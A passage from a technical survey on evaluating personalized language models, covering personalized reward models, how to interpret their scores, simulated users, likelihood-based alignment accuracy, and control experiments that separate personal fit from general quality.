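| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 evaluations for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 for the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The improvement from a single evaluation is convincing on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, the lead over SynthesizeMe could be noise, because it is three points and each figure has a standard error of about two. Repeating the evaluation also seems to matter more than adding similar users. Thirty-two evaluations for the user alone come within half a point of the best result, while using only similar users' histories is worse than using no user information. Adding too many of these histories also lowers accuracy, which fell back to about the level of a single evaluation with 16 of each kind.

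P-GenRM needs more computation per rating because it writes out its reasoning each time. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, though on their hardware the 24 evaluations per case raised the time for the whole Chatbot Arena test only from 14 minutes to 23. P-GenRM's prompt also presents a set of responses, usually two, for the model to compare, so the score of one response may depend on the others. To get a rating that doesn't depend on other responses, an evaluator would have to show the model one response at a time, and the accuracies in the table don't cover that use.

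### What the number means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same number to both scores in a pair changes no prediction. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, point out that this number can differ for every prompt and user:

r′(x, y, u) = r(x, y, u) + c(x, u)

Here c depends only on the prompt x and the user u, and training on pairs does not constrain its value.

In their example, a user's chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly. But if System A answered only the first prompt and System B only the second, A could average 100 by producing the rejected answer, while B averaged 1 by producing the chosen one.

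The constant cancels when both systems answer the same prompt for the same user, so the average difference between their scores is meaningful as long as every output is paired with one from the other system. If System B fails to answer a prompt and the evaluator excludes it from B's average, System A's score for that prompt must be excluded too. Otherwise the constant for that prompt stays in A's average but not in B's. Averages from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same reward model, prompts and users.

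For the same reason, a score of 7.1 doesn't mean that the user is 71% satisfied. PerSE is a partial exception because it learned from scores that reviewers gave. A 7 from PerSE is a prediction that this reviewer would give a 7, though a harsh reviewer's 7 may mean the same as a generous reviewer's 9.

The spread of the scores is a problem even when the constant cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who chooses very consistently gets large gaps between scores, and an erratic user gets small ones. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference, because someone may always pick the shorter answer without caring much about it.

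The fitting procedure also affects the spread. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn base scores and user weights together, as LoRe does. They point out that the split between the two isn't unique, because doubling all the weights and halving all the base scores gives the same predictions. They penalize large weights to keep the numbers stable. That penalty should most affect users who have supplied few choices, so these users will tend to get smaller gaps and count for less in an average.

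Suppose a reward model rates both systems for five users:

| User | B's score minus A's | Typical spread of this user's scores | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 0.5 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| 5 | −6.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −0.8 | | +0.6 |

The raw average favours System A because of one user. Dividing each user's difference by their typical spread gives users similar weight, and the average then favours System B. One could also convert each difference into a probability with the sigmoid function. The average predicted probability of choosing B is then 49.8%, effectively a tie, even though B scores higher for 80% of the users.

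These summaries differ in whether one near-certain preference outweighs four mild ones, and data on choices cannot determine whether it should. If the aim is to serve each user equally, the standardized average is the better default, ideally reported with the share of users who favour each system.

To measure the spread, the evaluator can score a fixed pool of responses to each prompt with the reward model, subtract each prompt's average, and compute the standard deviation of the remaining scores for each user. Without the subtraction, the arbitrary constants would inflate the spread. The pool should stay the same when the evaluator adds a new system to the comparison, or all the ratings will shift.

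Xu and colleagues address the constant during training by adding a small penalty that pulls the average score of each training pair toward zero. A pair scored 101 and 100 and a pair scored 1 and 0 both become 0.5 and −0.5. On two datasets, the penalty made scores more comparable across prompts and changed accuracy within pairs by no more than 0.02 points on average. The researchers then fit a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user chose a response with that score.

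They use the curve to label extra training data, but it would also make a rating easier to interpret. The rating still doesn't measure satisfaction, because a pair of terrible answers and a pair of excellent ones both centre on zero.

### How many choices a user has to supply

| Design | What a new user supplies |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with stated weights | The weights, and no choices |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 10 to 20 choices |
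| LoRe | 9 to 50 choices in two of its tests, about 4 in the third |
| Separate model | Typically thousands of choices |
| PerSE | Three past reviews with scores |
| P-GenRM | Three past choices |

Shenfeld and colleagues keep the number of questions low by adapting them to the user. After each answer, their method asks about the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain. In a test with real people, GPT-4o's answers steered by the fitted reward had a 67% win rate against its default answers. This suggests that a short questionnaire can produce a useful score, though some of the gain could come from answers that are better in general, not more personalized.

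Most of these methods need only a few examples from a new user because they have already learned from many other people. In LoRe's largest simulated test, each new user supplies nine choices, but the basis scores come from 1,000 earlier users with 45 choices each. P-GenRM and PerSE also had to learn from many users before three examples were enough for a new user.

Using more of a person's past choices improves accuracy up to a point. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 60% with one past choice, 65% with two and 73% with either three or four. Xu and colleagues found that raising the number from 10 to 50 improved accuracy for new simulated users only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Their method fits only a few weights per person, so a small number of choices is probably enough. *PersRM-R1* (2025) uses a reward model that reasons in text and can work from a single example.

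Most of these methods can't be used for people who have a history but no recorded choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate texts using only the user's profile. On three collections of Amazon, Yelp and Google data, it matched the best method that needed labelled choices. But the comparison used word overlap with a reference text, which is a crude stand-in for what a person likes.

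For a user with no profile and no recorded choices, a reward model can only predict an average user's rating. It makes sense to report results for new users separately, because performance on users in the training data can be misleading. In the PRISM test by Bose and colleagues, PAL ranked 70.8% of pairs correctly for users in its training data and 59.0% for new users. A model with no information about any user ranked 61.0% correctly for the new users. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups.

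### Outputs unlike the training data

There is no reason to expect a reward model to be accurate on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, and a weighted sum can overrate text that does very well on one heavily weighted attribute and poorly on the others. For a user with weights of 0.2 for practicality, 0.8 for brevity and zero for theory, System B's public-speaking answer scores 7.2, but a one-word answer, "Practice", might get 2 for practicality and 10 for brevity, for a total of 8.4. The empty summaries that Li and colleagues obtained for readers who liked brevity are an extreme case of the same error. Users' real choices between ordinary answers won't reveal this error, because nobody was offered a one-word answer.

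A change of subject can also make the scores less accurate. PerSE's correlation with reviewers fell from 0.345 on movie plots to 0.217 on Amazon book reviews, which it had not trained on. The baseline that averages past scores fell more, from 0.301 to 0.146, so the book ratings were probably harder for any method to predict.

SynthesizeMe did worse when the task changed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding its personas to an ordinary judge raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56% to 61%. On the Amazon, Yelp and Google data, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* used a judge with such personas to pick the best of 64 candidate texts. The judge achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and a judge without the personas did no worse. The measure was again word overlap, so the judge may have been better than this suggests, but good results on chat clearly don't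 guarantee good results on other tasks.

P-GenRM's test on unfamiliar data is closer to what an evaluator wants from ratings. Zhang and colleagues had six language models answer questions from LaMP-QA, a benchmark built from online Q&A forums, and compared P-GenRM's ranking of the six with a reference ranking. The average rank correlation across three subject areas was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model roughly 30 times larger.

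With six models to rank, that gap is the smallest possible, equivalent to swapping two neighbours in one of the three rankings. Three language models also produced the reference ranking from each user's requirements, so the test measures agreement with other models, not with the users.

Ratings can also fail because the input is too long. Xu and colleagues cut off each prompt and response after 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. If an evaluator did the same with a long profile and a long answer, the reward model might score the answer without its ending.

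An evaluator can look for these problems by rating some deliberately bad outputs: a one-word answer, a good answer to a different question, and a text that only repeats the user's stated preferences. If any of them is rated higher than ordinary answers, the high ratings of real outputs need checking. Reading the ten highest-rated outputs for a few users is also quick and often reveals a pattern.

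### General reward models as a substitute

Many evaluations that report "reward scores" for personalization use general reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or humor instead of a personalized one. They count a higher humor score as success for a user who asked for humor. This can show that the system followed an instruction, but not that the user would find the joke funny, because the same text gets the same score whether the user likes dry wit or slapstick.

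Weighting the general scores differently for each user personalizes the total, but the dimensions remain generic. A weighted sum works well if users agree on what counts as brief and differ only in how much they want brevity. Humor is harder because users may also disagree about what counts as funny.

Bose and colleagues explain that the substitute is so common because a stored dataset contains people's choices between old responses, but the same people aren't available to judge new ones. They warn that evaluators trained on a single overall ranking tend to favour majority tastes. The ratings are therefore least reliable for the users whom personalization is meant to help most.

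### Simulated users made from reward models

PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted combination of ten general reward models, so it can score any new output, and that score is the user's exact rating by definition. A dataset collected from real people can't provide exact ratings for new outputs.

A rating can reflect general quality rather than personalization, even when it is calculated with the user's exact weights. Zollo and colleagues gave a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a few example responses before it answered each simulated user, then scored its answers with that user's own weights. Ratings were highest when the examples were the user's favourite responses. But the chatbot also scored higher than it did without examples when it was given the user's least favourite responses, falsely labelled as favourites. All the examples came from stronger models, so the chatbot could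 improve by copying them even when the information about the user was wrong.

Testing reward models on these users is also circular. LoRe assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of a few basic scores, and PersonalLLM defines its users the same way. LoRe ranked 94% to 96% of pairs correctly for these users, but for real people it ranked only about 66% correctly on Reddit summaries and 71% on PRISM. Part of the drop is unavoidable because real people, unlike simulated users, are inconsistent. The simulated pairs were also easy, since each contrasted a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Even a model with no information about the user ranked 86% to 93% of them correctly.

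Success on simulated users shows that a method can recover hidden weights from a few choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tests this by giving synthetic users known preferences and counting how often the recovered preferences match the right user. For real people, nobody knows the true weights, or whether weights describe their tastes.

Zollo and colleagues offer some evidence that their simulated users resemble people. On a set of survey questions, the simulated population's answers were closer to those of the US public than the answers of any language model in an earlier study. But this comparison concerns the mix of opinions across the population, which could match the public's even if no single simulated user resembled a real person.

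They defend the benchmark by analogy with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test, among other things, whether models can tell apart 120 breeds of dog. Nobody needs that particular skill, but methods that improved results on ImageNet later worked on other tasks. The analogy is reasonable for methods that learn from few choices. It is weaker for evaluation, because ImageNet's photographs show real dogs, while the benchmark's preferences don't come from real people.

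## Alignment accuracy: ranking pairs with known preferences

To compute alignment accuracy, the evaluator has a model score both responses in each reference pair and counts how often the one that the user prefers scores higher:

alignment accuracy = (pairs ranked in the user's order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Papers differ in how they count ties, in which a model gives both responses in a pair the same score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a tie half credit, while *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) counts it as correct. A model that gave every response the same score would therefore be 50% accurate under the first rule and 100% accurate under the second. Ties almost never occur when the scores are probabilities, but a model that rates answers from 1 to 10 will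 produce many.

### Three measurements called accuracy

| Measurement | What ranks the pair | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based accuracy | The probabilities that the system under test gives to the two responses | Whether the system is more likely to write the preferred text than the other one |
| Reward-model accuracy | A separate reward model's scores | Whether the reward model can rate outputs for this user |
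| Judge agreement | A language model's verdict after reading both responses | Whether the judge is fit to compute a win rate |

Only likelihood-based accuracy measures the personalized system itself. P-GenRM's 75.9% on Chatbot Arena is a reward model's accuracy, and GPT-4's 73% on PRISM is a judge's agreement rate, so neither number would change if the users' chatbot got worse.

Papers don't always distinguish the three measures. Guan and colleagues' survey describes alignment accuracy as likelihood-based, but the example it cites, by Park and colleagues, measured reward-model accuracy.

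Researchers trained reward models on 5,373 choices from each of the five most active annotators in the Reddit TL;DR data. They then counted how often the models scored the chosen summary above the rejected one on another 1,238 choices per person. With Llama 3 8B as the base, reward models fitted to each person or to two clusters of people were significantly more accurate than one model for everyone. This held when training also adjusted the upper layers of the language model, but training only a final layer for each person worked less well. All five annotators were in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the method ranks pairs for a new user.

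### Computing the likelihood of a response

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To score a ready-made response, the evaluator feeds the model the user profile, the prompt and then the response, and reads the probability of each response token given everything before it. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) defines the user information broadly enough to include earlier conversations as well as demographics. The probability of the whole response is the product:

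π(y | x, u) = π(y₁ | x, u) × π(y₂ | x, u, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, u, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the response is "Start with a story" and its four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.054. Products over hundreds of tokens become too small for a computer to store reliably, so evaluators add the logarithms of the probabilities instead: −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.51 − 0.11 = −2.92. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable text.

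The sum should cover the response, including the special token that marks its end, but not the profile or the prompt. Without the end token, an answer cut off mid-sentence always scores at least as high as the complete answer.

Each extra token can only lower the sum, so longer responses tend to lose. *Length normalization* corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. The correction can reverse a ranking:

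| | Preferred response | Other response | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 60 | |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −120 | −90 | Wrong |
| Mean per token | −1.2 | −1.5 | Correct |

The model gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token. But the preferred response's total log-probability is 30 lower than the other response's, so the model is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely to generate the other one.

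Both formulas have drawbacks. The sum reflects the model's probability of writing that exact text, which likelihood-based accuracy is supposed to test, but length can dominate it. The mean removes most of the length effect. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to generate text according to length-normalized probabilities, so the mean doesn't describe how the system writes. It can also overrate long answers with a lot of predictable boilerplate.

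The sum is especially misleading for personalization because, even when the model has no profile, it will rank most pairs correctly for a user who likes short answers and get most wrong for a user who likes detail. An evaluator should report accuracy under both formulas and show separate results for pairs where the preferred response is longer.

### Subtracting a reference model

Another variant compares the system with a *reference model*, usually the model from which its training started:

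score = log π(y | x, u) − log π_ref(y | x)

Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model, because any language model defines such a score without further training. Their version also multiplies the score by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose the reference model's sums for the two responses in the table are −130 and −95. The preferred response then scores −120 + 130 = 10 and the other scores −90 + 95 = 5, so the ranking is correct. Training has made both responses more probable, but it has increased the preferred one's probability by a larger factor.

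This score measures what training changed, but the system in the example is still ten trillion times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues consider the plain likelihood more important in practice because people use the trained model's text, not its difference from an older model. Papers on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on response pairs without a separate reward model, often report the subtracted version as "reward accuracy". Reward accuracy can be much higher than the plain version.

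If the system is personalized only through its prompt, the natural reference is the same model without the profile. The score then measures how much the profile raises the probability of each response. Much of the effect of length and general quality cancels, because both affect the model's probabilities with or without the profile.

### Low scores after preference training

In 2024 the conventional view was that training on preferences teaches a model to give preferred responses a higher probability. Chen and colleagues checked this with 14 open models, from the small GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters, on samples of up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the models:

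| Dataset | Source of the labels | Using the sum | Using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | Crowdworkers | 46–47% | 50–53% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Reddit votes | 23–25% | 41–45% |
| Alpaca Farm, validation set | Several human raters per pair | 39–42% | 50–56% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic | 66–80% | 57–95% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of these results are poor. Preference training also made little difference. On Alpaca Farm, using the mean, the four models with this training were between 0.2 points less accurate and 2 points more accurate than their counterparts without it.

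In the first three datasets, the sums for all 14 models are within about three points of each other, even though GPT-2 is far weaker than the 7-billion-parameter models. This is probably because the sum mostly reflects which response is shorter.

The chance level is 50% for a pair but lower when a longer ranking must be entirely correct. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if all four were in the right order. Random guessing would be correct 1 time in 24, or 4.2% of the time, and the models scored 1% to 4%. Splitting each set of four into six pairs would make the result easier to compare with others.

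Their explanation concerns the DPO training objective. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · g)

Here g is the amount by which training has improved the preferred response's log-probability relative to the other's. The setting β controls how strongly the objective ties the model to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the model starts with the sums in the worked example, the preferred response is 30 behind:

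| Stage of training | g | Loss | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.69 | 30 behind |
| Loss halved | 9 | 0.35 | 21 behind |
| Ranking about to flip | 30 | 0.05 | Level |

The loss can therefore fall a long way while the ranking stays wrong. Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model originally ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap in pairs that were already correct.

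They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would produce. On Alpaca Farm, the four preference-trained models were 19 to 59 percentage points below the median of these ideal accuracies. That shortfall is probably exaggerated, because they treated a preference as about 99.9% certain when all the raters of a pair agreed, and four people agreeing is weak evidence for that. If only 70% of people preferred the longer response in the worked example, perfect training would close only 8.5 of the 30 points.

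The same caution applies to one user's data, because a single recorded choice doesn't show that the person would choose the same way every time. The experiments included no user profiles, and the models are now old, but the arithmetic of the loss holds for any personalized system trained with DPO.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Likelihood scoring requires the probability of text that the evaluator supplies. An interface that gives probabilities only for the tokens a model generates isn't enough, because the model will rarely generate a long reference response word for word. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the evaluator can compute the probabilities directly. Commercial providers decide what to expose and can change it, so before collecting pairs, an evaluator should confirm that the interface returns log-probabilities for *input* text for the exact model version they plan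 to use.

Alignment accuracy is difficult to measure for models that reason before answering, even with full access to the model. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it, and one prompt can lead to many chains of reasoning. The evaluator can average the answer's probability over a sample of these chains, which is slow, or turn the reasoning off, which tests a different system.

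The obvious substitute is to show the model both responses and ask which one the user would choose. The prompt in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) includes the user's profile and asks for a prediction of that person's preference, not the model's own opinion or the objectively best answer. The model must reply with a single letter, A or B. If the interface gives the raw scores (logits) for those two letters, they convert to a probability:

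p(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 give A a probability of 80%. This needs probabilities for only one generated token, which is much less than scoring two whole responses requires.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) avoids token probabilities because they may be poorly calibrated in chat models. Instead, it asks a judge the same question four times and counts the answers. After smoothing, three votes out of four become a probability of 70%, and four out of four become 90%. All four votes agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts, so the method often can't distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one. This has little effect on alignment accuracy, which uses only the direction of the preference.

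The judge in that paper was fairly stable. Its results before and after the experimenters swapped the A and B labels had a correlation of about 0.9. It slightly preferred shorter answers and whichever answer was labelled A.

Asking the model which response the user would prefer is an adequate test of whether it can recognize what the user wants. *HyperTrace* (2026) uses this method to check whether a profile the system inferred from past interactions contains enough information to recover the user's choices. But asking doesn't replace likelihood-based accuracy, because a model may correctly answer that the user would choose practical tips and still be more likely to write about Aristotle when it isn't asked to choose.

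There is also some evidence that the two kinds of score behave differently. Razin and colleagues tested a version that asks a model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their main conclusions about ordinary reward models also held for this version, whereas likelihood scores depended more on exact wording. Evaluators should therefore report results from asking under a separate name, and they should ask about each pair in both orders.

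### Where the pairs come from

Users' own choices are the best source of labels because they are first-person judgments, but they are noisy. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model will appear 85% accurate, and a model that is 80% accurate will appear 71% accurate. PRISM's 1-to-100 scores reveal some of the doubtful labels, since a user who scored two responses 71 and 70 could easily have ranked them in the opposite order. Dropping such pairs reduces the noise but also makes the test easier, because the remaining pairs differ more in general quality.

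Ratings of whole conversations are harder to use. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants rank four models after two-minute conversations in each of four subject areas. Each ranking implies six pairwise comparisons, or 24 per person, but these comparisons aren't independent and don't show which individual responses the person liked. Participants also ranked the models by how personalized each one felt. Evaluators studying preferences should use the preference ranking, because an answer can feel personal without being better.

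Labels from annotators are easier to collect in bulk, but they usually reflect what the annotator or a crowd likes. In Stanford Human Preferences, the preferred Reddit reply is the one that was posted later but got more votes. This method finds popular replies but can't show what any one reader wanted. Majority labels are even worse for testing personalization, because they penalize a system for correctly serving someone in the minority.

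Simulated personas make it practical to label preferences at a large scale. In the survey by Guan and colleagues, six of the ten datasets for training personalized models rely on AI feedback. One of them, ALIGNX, has 1.3 million examples ranked by AI. The labels are cheap and can be very consistent, but they reflect one model's predictions of what a person with a given description would prefer. A system built on the same model may score well because it shares the labelling model's stereotypes.

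The fourth approach is to write one response that meets a user's stated criteria and another that breaks them, as *Personalized RewardBench* does. The reason for the label is then known, but the writing process can leave clues. If the good response always repeats the user's wording, or the bad one is always vaguer, a model can pick the winner without checking either response against the user's criteria.

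The Synthetic Instruct pairs above look easy. GPT-2 ranked 81.5% of them correctly using the mean, but its accuracy was close to chance on HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm. The preferred texts in Synthetic Instruct were probably easier to predict, since such a weak model is unlikely to have understood which answers were better.

An evaluator can look for such clues by ranking the pairs with a crude rule, such as "choose the longer response", or with a model that is given only the responses, without the prompt or the profile. If either method picks the preferred response much more than 50% of the time, the pairs need revision. A stronger design uses each pair twice, for two users with opposite tastes. The practical user prefers the public-speaking tips and the student of rhetoric prefers the response on Aristotle, so no feature of the text alone can predict both labels.

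Familiar wording can also affect likelihood scores. Razin and colleagues trained likelihood-based and ordinary reward models on the same data, using six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The likelihood-based models usually did worse when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, although they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They had learned more about particular tokens and less about meaning. Evaluators can test for this problem by paraphrasing a sample of reference pairs, confirming that the user's preference still applies, and checking whether the scores still rank the responses in the same order.

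### Ranking well without writing well

A reference pair contains only two of the many answers a system could write, so it reveals little about the answer the user will receive. Suppose the log-probabilities are −80 for the preferred response and −90 for the other. The ranking is correct, but the system will practically never write either response, since e⁻⁸⁰ is about 10⁻³⁵. This isn't a fault in itself, because any particular long answer is improbable.

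In an extreme case, Razin and colleagues gave a small language model descriptions of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, and trained it to prefer *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Scored relative to its reference model, the trained model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but when asked to produce routes, it produced none that were correct.

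They also proved that, in general, a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a fixed margin while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by at most a constant factor. With a margin of 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained one might still need about 45 million. Writing a practical answer about public speaking is far easier than that, so the gap between ranking and writing should usually be smaller for personalization. The proof shows only that a large gap is possible despite high accuracy.

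Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate during ordinary preference training of Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers explicitly do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

Alignment accuracy remains popular for monitoring training because it takes few resources to compute. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a new training method, uses it as the main measure of progress because win rates take too many resources to compute repeatedly. This is sensible, provided someone also reads or judges the outputs before choosing the final model.

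A theoretical objection to relying on pairs alone is that alignment accuracy gives a pair the same weight however often the system writes such responses. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that only a form of win rate accounts for both people's preferences and how common different responses are in the data.

Comparing reference pairs with the system's own writing can make them more informative. *HyperTrace* has a model judge whether the system's new answer is closer to the response the user chose than to the ones the user rejected. This would catch a system that ranks the practical tips first but writes about Aristotle. But it would undervalue a good answer that resembles none of the stored responses, because the user's choice was only the best of the responses offered.

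## Controls that show whether a score reflects this user

A reward model that ranks 76% of a user's reference pairs correctly may have learned nothing about that user, because in many pairs the preferred response may just be the better one in general. General quality can also raise a win rate or a rating, and it seems to explain most of GPT-4's agreement with PRISM users.

Four controls help to separate personal fit from general quality:

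| Control | Win rate | Rating | Alignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic baseline | Compare the system with the same system without the profile | Subtract the rating of the output written without the profile | Rank the same pairs without the profile |
| Another user's profile | Compare it with an output written for someone else | Subtract the rating of an output written for someone else | Rank the same pairs with someone else's profile |
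| Shuffled profile | Compare it with an output written from a scrambled profile | Subtract the rating of an output written from a scrambled profile | Rank the same pairs with a scrambled profile |
| Consistency ceiling | Have users repeat some comparisons | Check how well ratings predict choices that users repeat | Have users label some pairs twice |

In the first three controls, the prompts, the labels and the user whose preferences count all stay the same. Win rate and reward-model rating each involve two profiles, one used by the system and one used by the evaluator, so the experimenter should change only one at a time.

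### The generic baseline

The gain from a profile is the score with it minus the score without it, provided nothing else differs. P-GenRM averaged up to 32 evaluations on PRISM, while the generic reward model it beat scored each response once. Some of P-GenRM's lead could come from the extra evaluations, so a fair baseline would average the same number.

The baseline model should also be trained without user histories. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into 15 categories using six articles from a user's history. It was right 79.4% of the time with the history and 74.5% when they removed the history at test time, an apparent gain of 4.8 points. But a model trained without histories reached 77.1%, so the real gain was 2.3 points. The first model did worse than necessary without a history because it had learned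 to rely on one.

For win rates, it also helps to run the judge both with and without the user's profile. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had seven assistants answer 1,000 queries based on real conversations, once with the user's profile and once without. A reward model then compared the two answers. The profile-free answer won 62.5% of the time when the reward model did not have the profile, and 54.8% when it did. The personalized answers therefore suited the profiles better than an evaluation without profiles would suggest, but they still lost on average. One possible reason is that most assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most tended to lose most often.

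Users' own judgments also show that personalization can fail to beat the generic baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. Automatic evaluators chose the answers with memories substantially more often than the users did. The researchers selected pairs in which the memories made a large difference, so these weren't typical answers.

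A generic baseline can also show that a personalization method adds nothing. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found that, in most cases, models given retrieved fragments of a user's history scored about the same as models given no information about the user.

### Personalized RewardBench without profiles

*Personalized RewardBench* shows how well a model can score on a personalization benchmark without a user profile. Its 2,830 response pairs cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question comes from a different user and has about five criteria for what that user wants from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them.

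The researchers then tested 17 reward models and language models without showing them the profiles or the criteria. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 75.94% in lifestyle, 75.51% in society and 72.36% in arts. The paper presents these results as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization, but the models had no information about the user. The results are better read as a high generic baseline. A personalized model that scored 76% in lifestyle would have shown almost no gain from its profile.

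The paper also states that the two responses in a pair differ exclusively in how well they fit the user. Its own human ratings contradict this. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the three subject areas, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Preferred responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
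| Fit to the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The preferred responses differ from the others by far the most in how well they fit the criteria, and all the responses are good by ordinary standards. But the preferred responses were also rated higher on every general quality. The raters could see the criteria, which may have influenced their other ratings. Responses written to avoid what the user cares about are probably also often less helpful in general.

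In one of the paper's examples, the user's criteria include communication with a supervisor. The preferred response suggests a structured conversation, while the other focuses on technical detail. Most people would also prefer the first, and the paper acknowledges that personal criteria partly overlap with universal ones.

Writing style is a smaller concern. Simple classifiers that used only function words, such as "the" and "of", or only features such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time. The paper concludes that this rules out stylistic shortcuts, although those accuracies are well above the 50% expected from guessing. Its paraphrasing test is better evidence, because rewording every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. Those models probably weren't relying on style, but a model trained on pairs made the same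 way could still learn to rely on it.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. A personalized model could therefore gain a lot by inferring the criteria from a user's history, but this is hard to do. Adding the raw history to the prompt of an existing reward model generally lowered accuracy. In reward models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, by at most 7.4 points. These gains are uncertain because the paper's description suggests that some of the versions "without" a profile still received information about the user.

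### Another user's profile

A gain over the generic baseline doesn't prove that a system has learned about the user. Any profile can help by showing what good answers look like or what subjects are likely to come up. In the PersonalLLM experiments, a chatbot improved even when its examples were the user's least favourite responses. The next control therefore gives the model someone else's profile but still scores its answers against the original user's preferences. If the score hardly falls, most of the gain didn't come from information specific to that user.

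The choice of the other user matters a great deal. A random person's history differs in subject as well as taste, as the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues shows:

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similarity | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
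| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

In the random-user control, the model scores ten points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's. Most of that gap reflects harm from the off-topic history, which puts the model about eight points below one trained with no history. When the researchers replaced the articles with only their category labels, the gap was still 86% as large.

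A similar user's profile is a stricter control, but it can be too strict because two people with similar histories may share the same tastes. In that case, a small gap in scores means only that the system would do about as well with either profile.

The advantage of using a user's own history over a similar user's was also much larger for people in the training data (3.2 points) than for new users (0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2). The model may have learned to recognize particular users from their histories. Evaluators should run this control on people who are not in the training data.

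For ratings, it is tempting to score one output with two users' reward models and compare the numbers. That doesn't work, because each user's scores can contain a different arbitrary constant. A better approach is to have the system write an output for each of two users and score both outputs with both reward models:

personal gain = [r₁(y₁) − r₁(y₂)] + [r₂(y₂) − r₂(y₁)]

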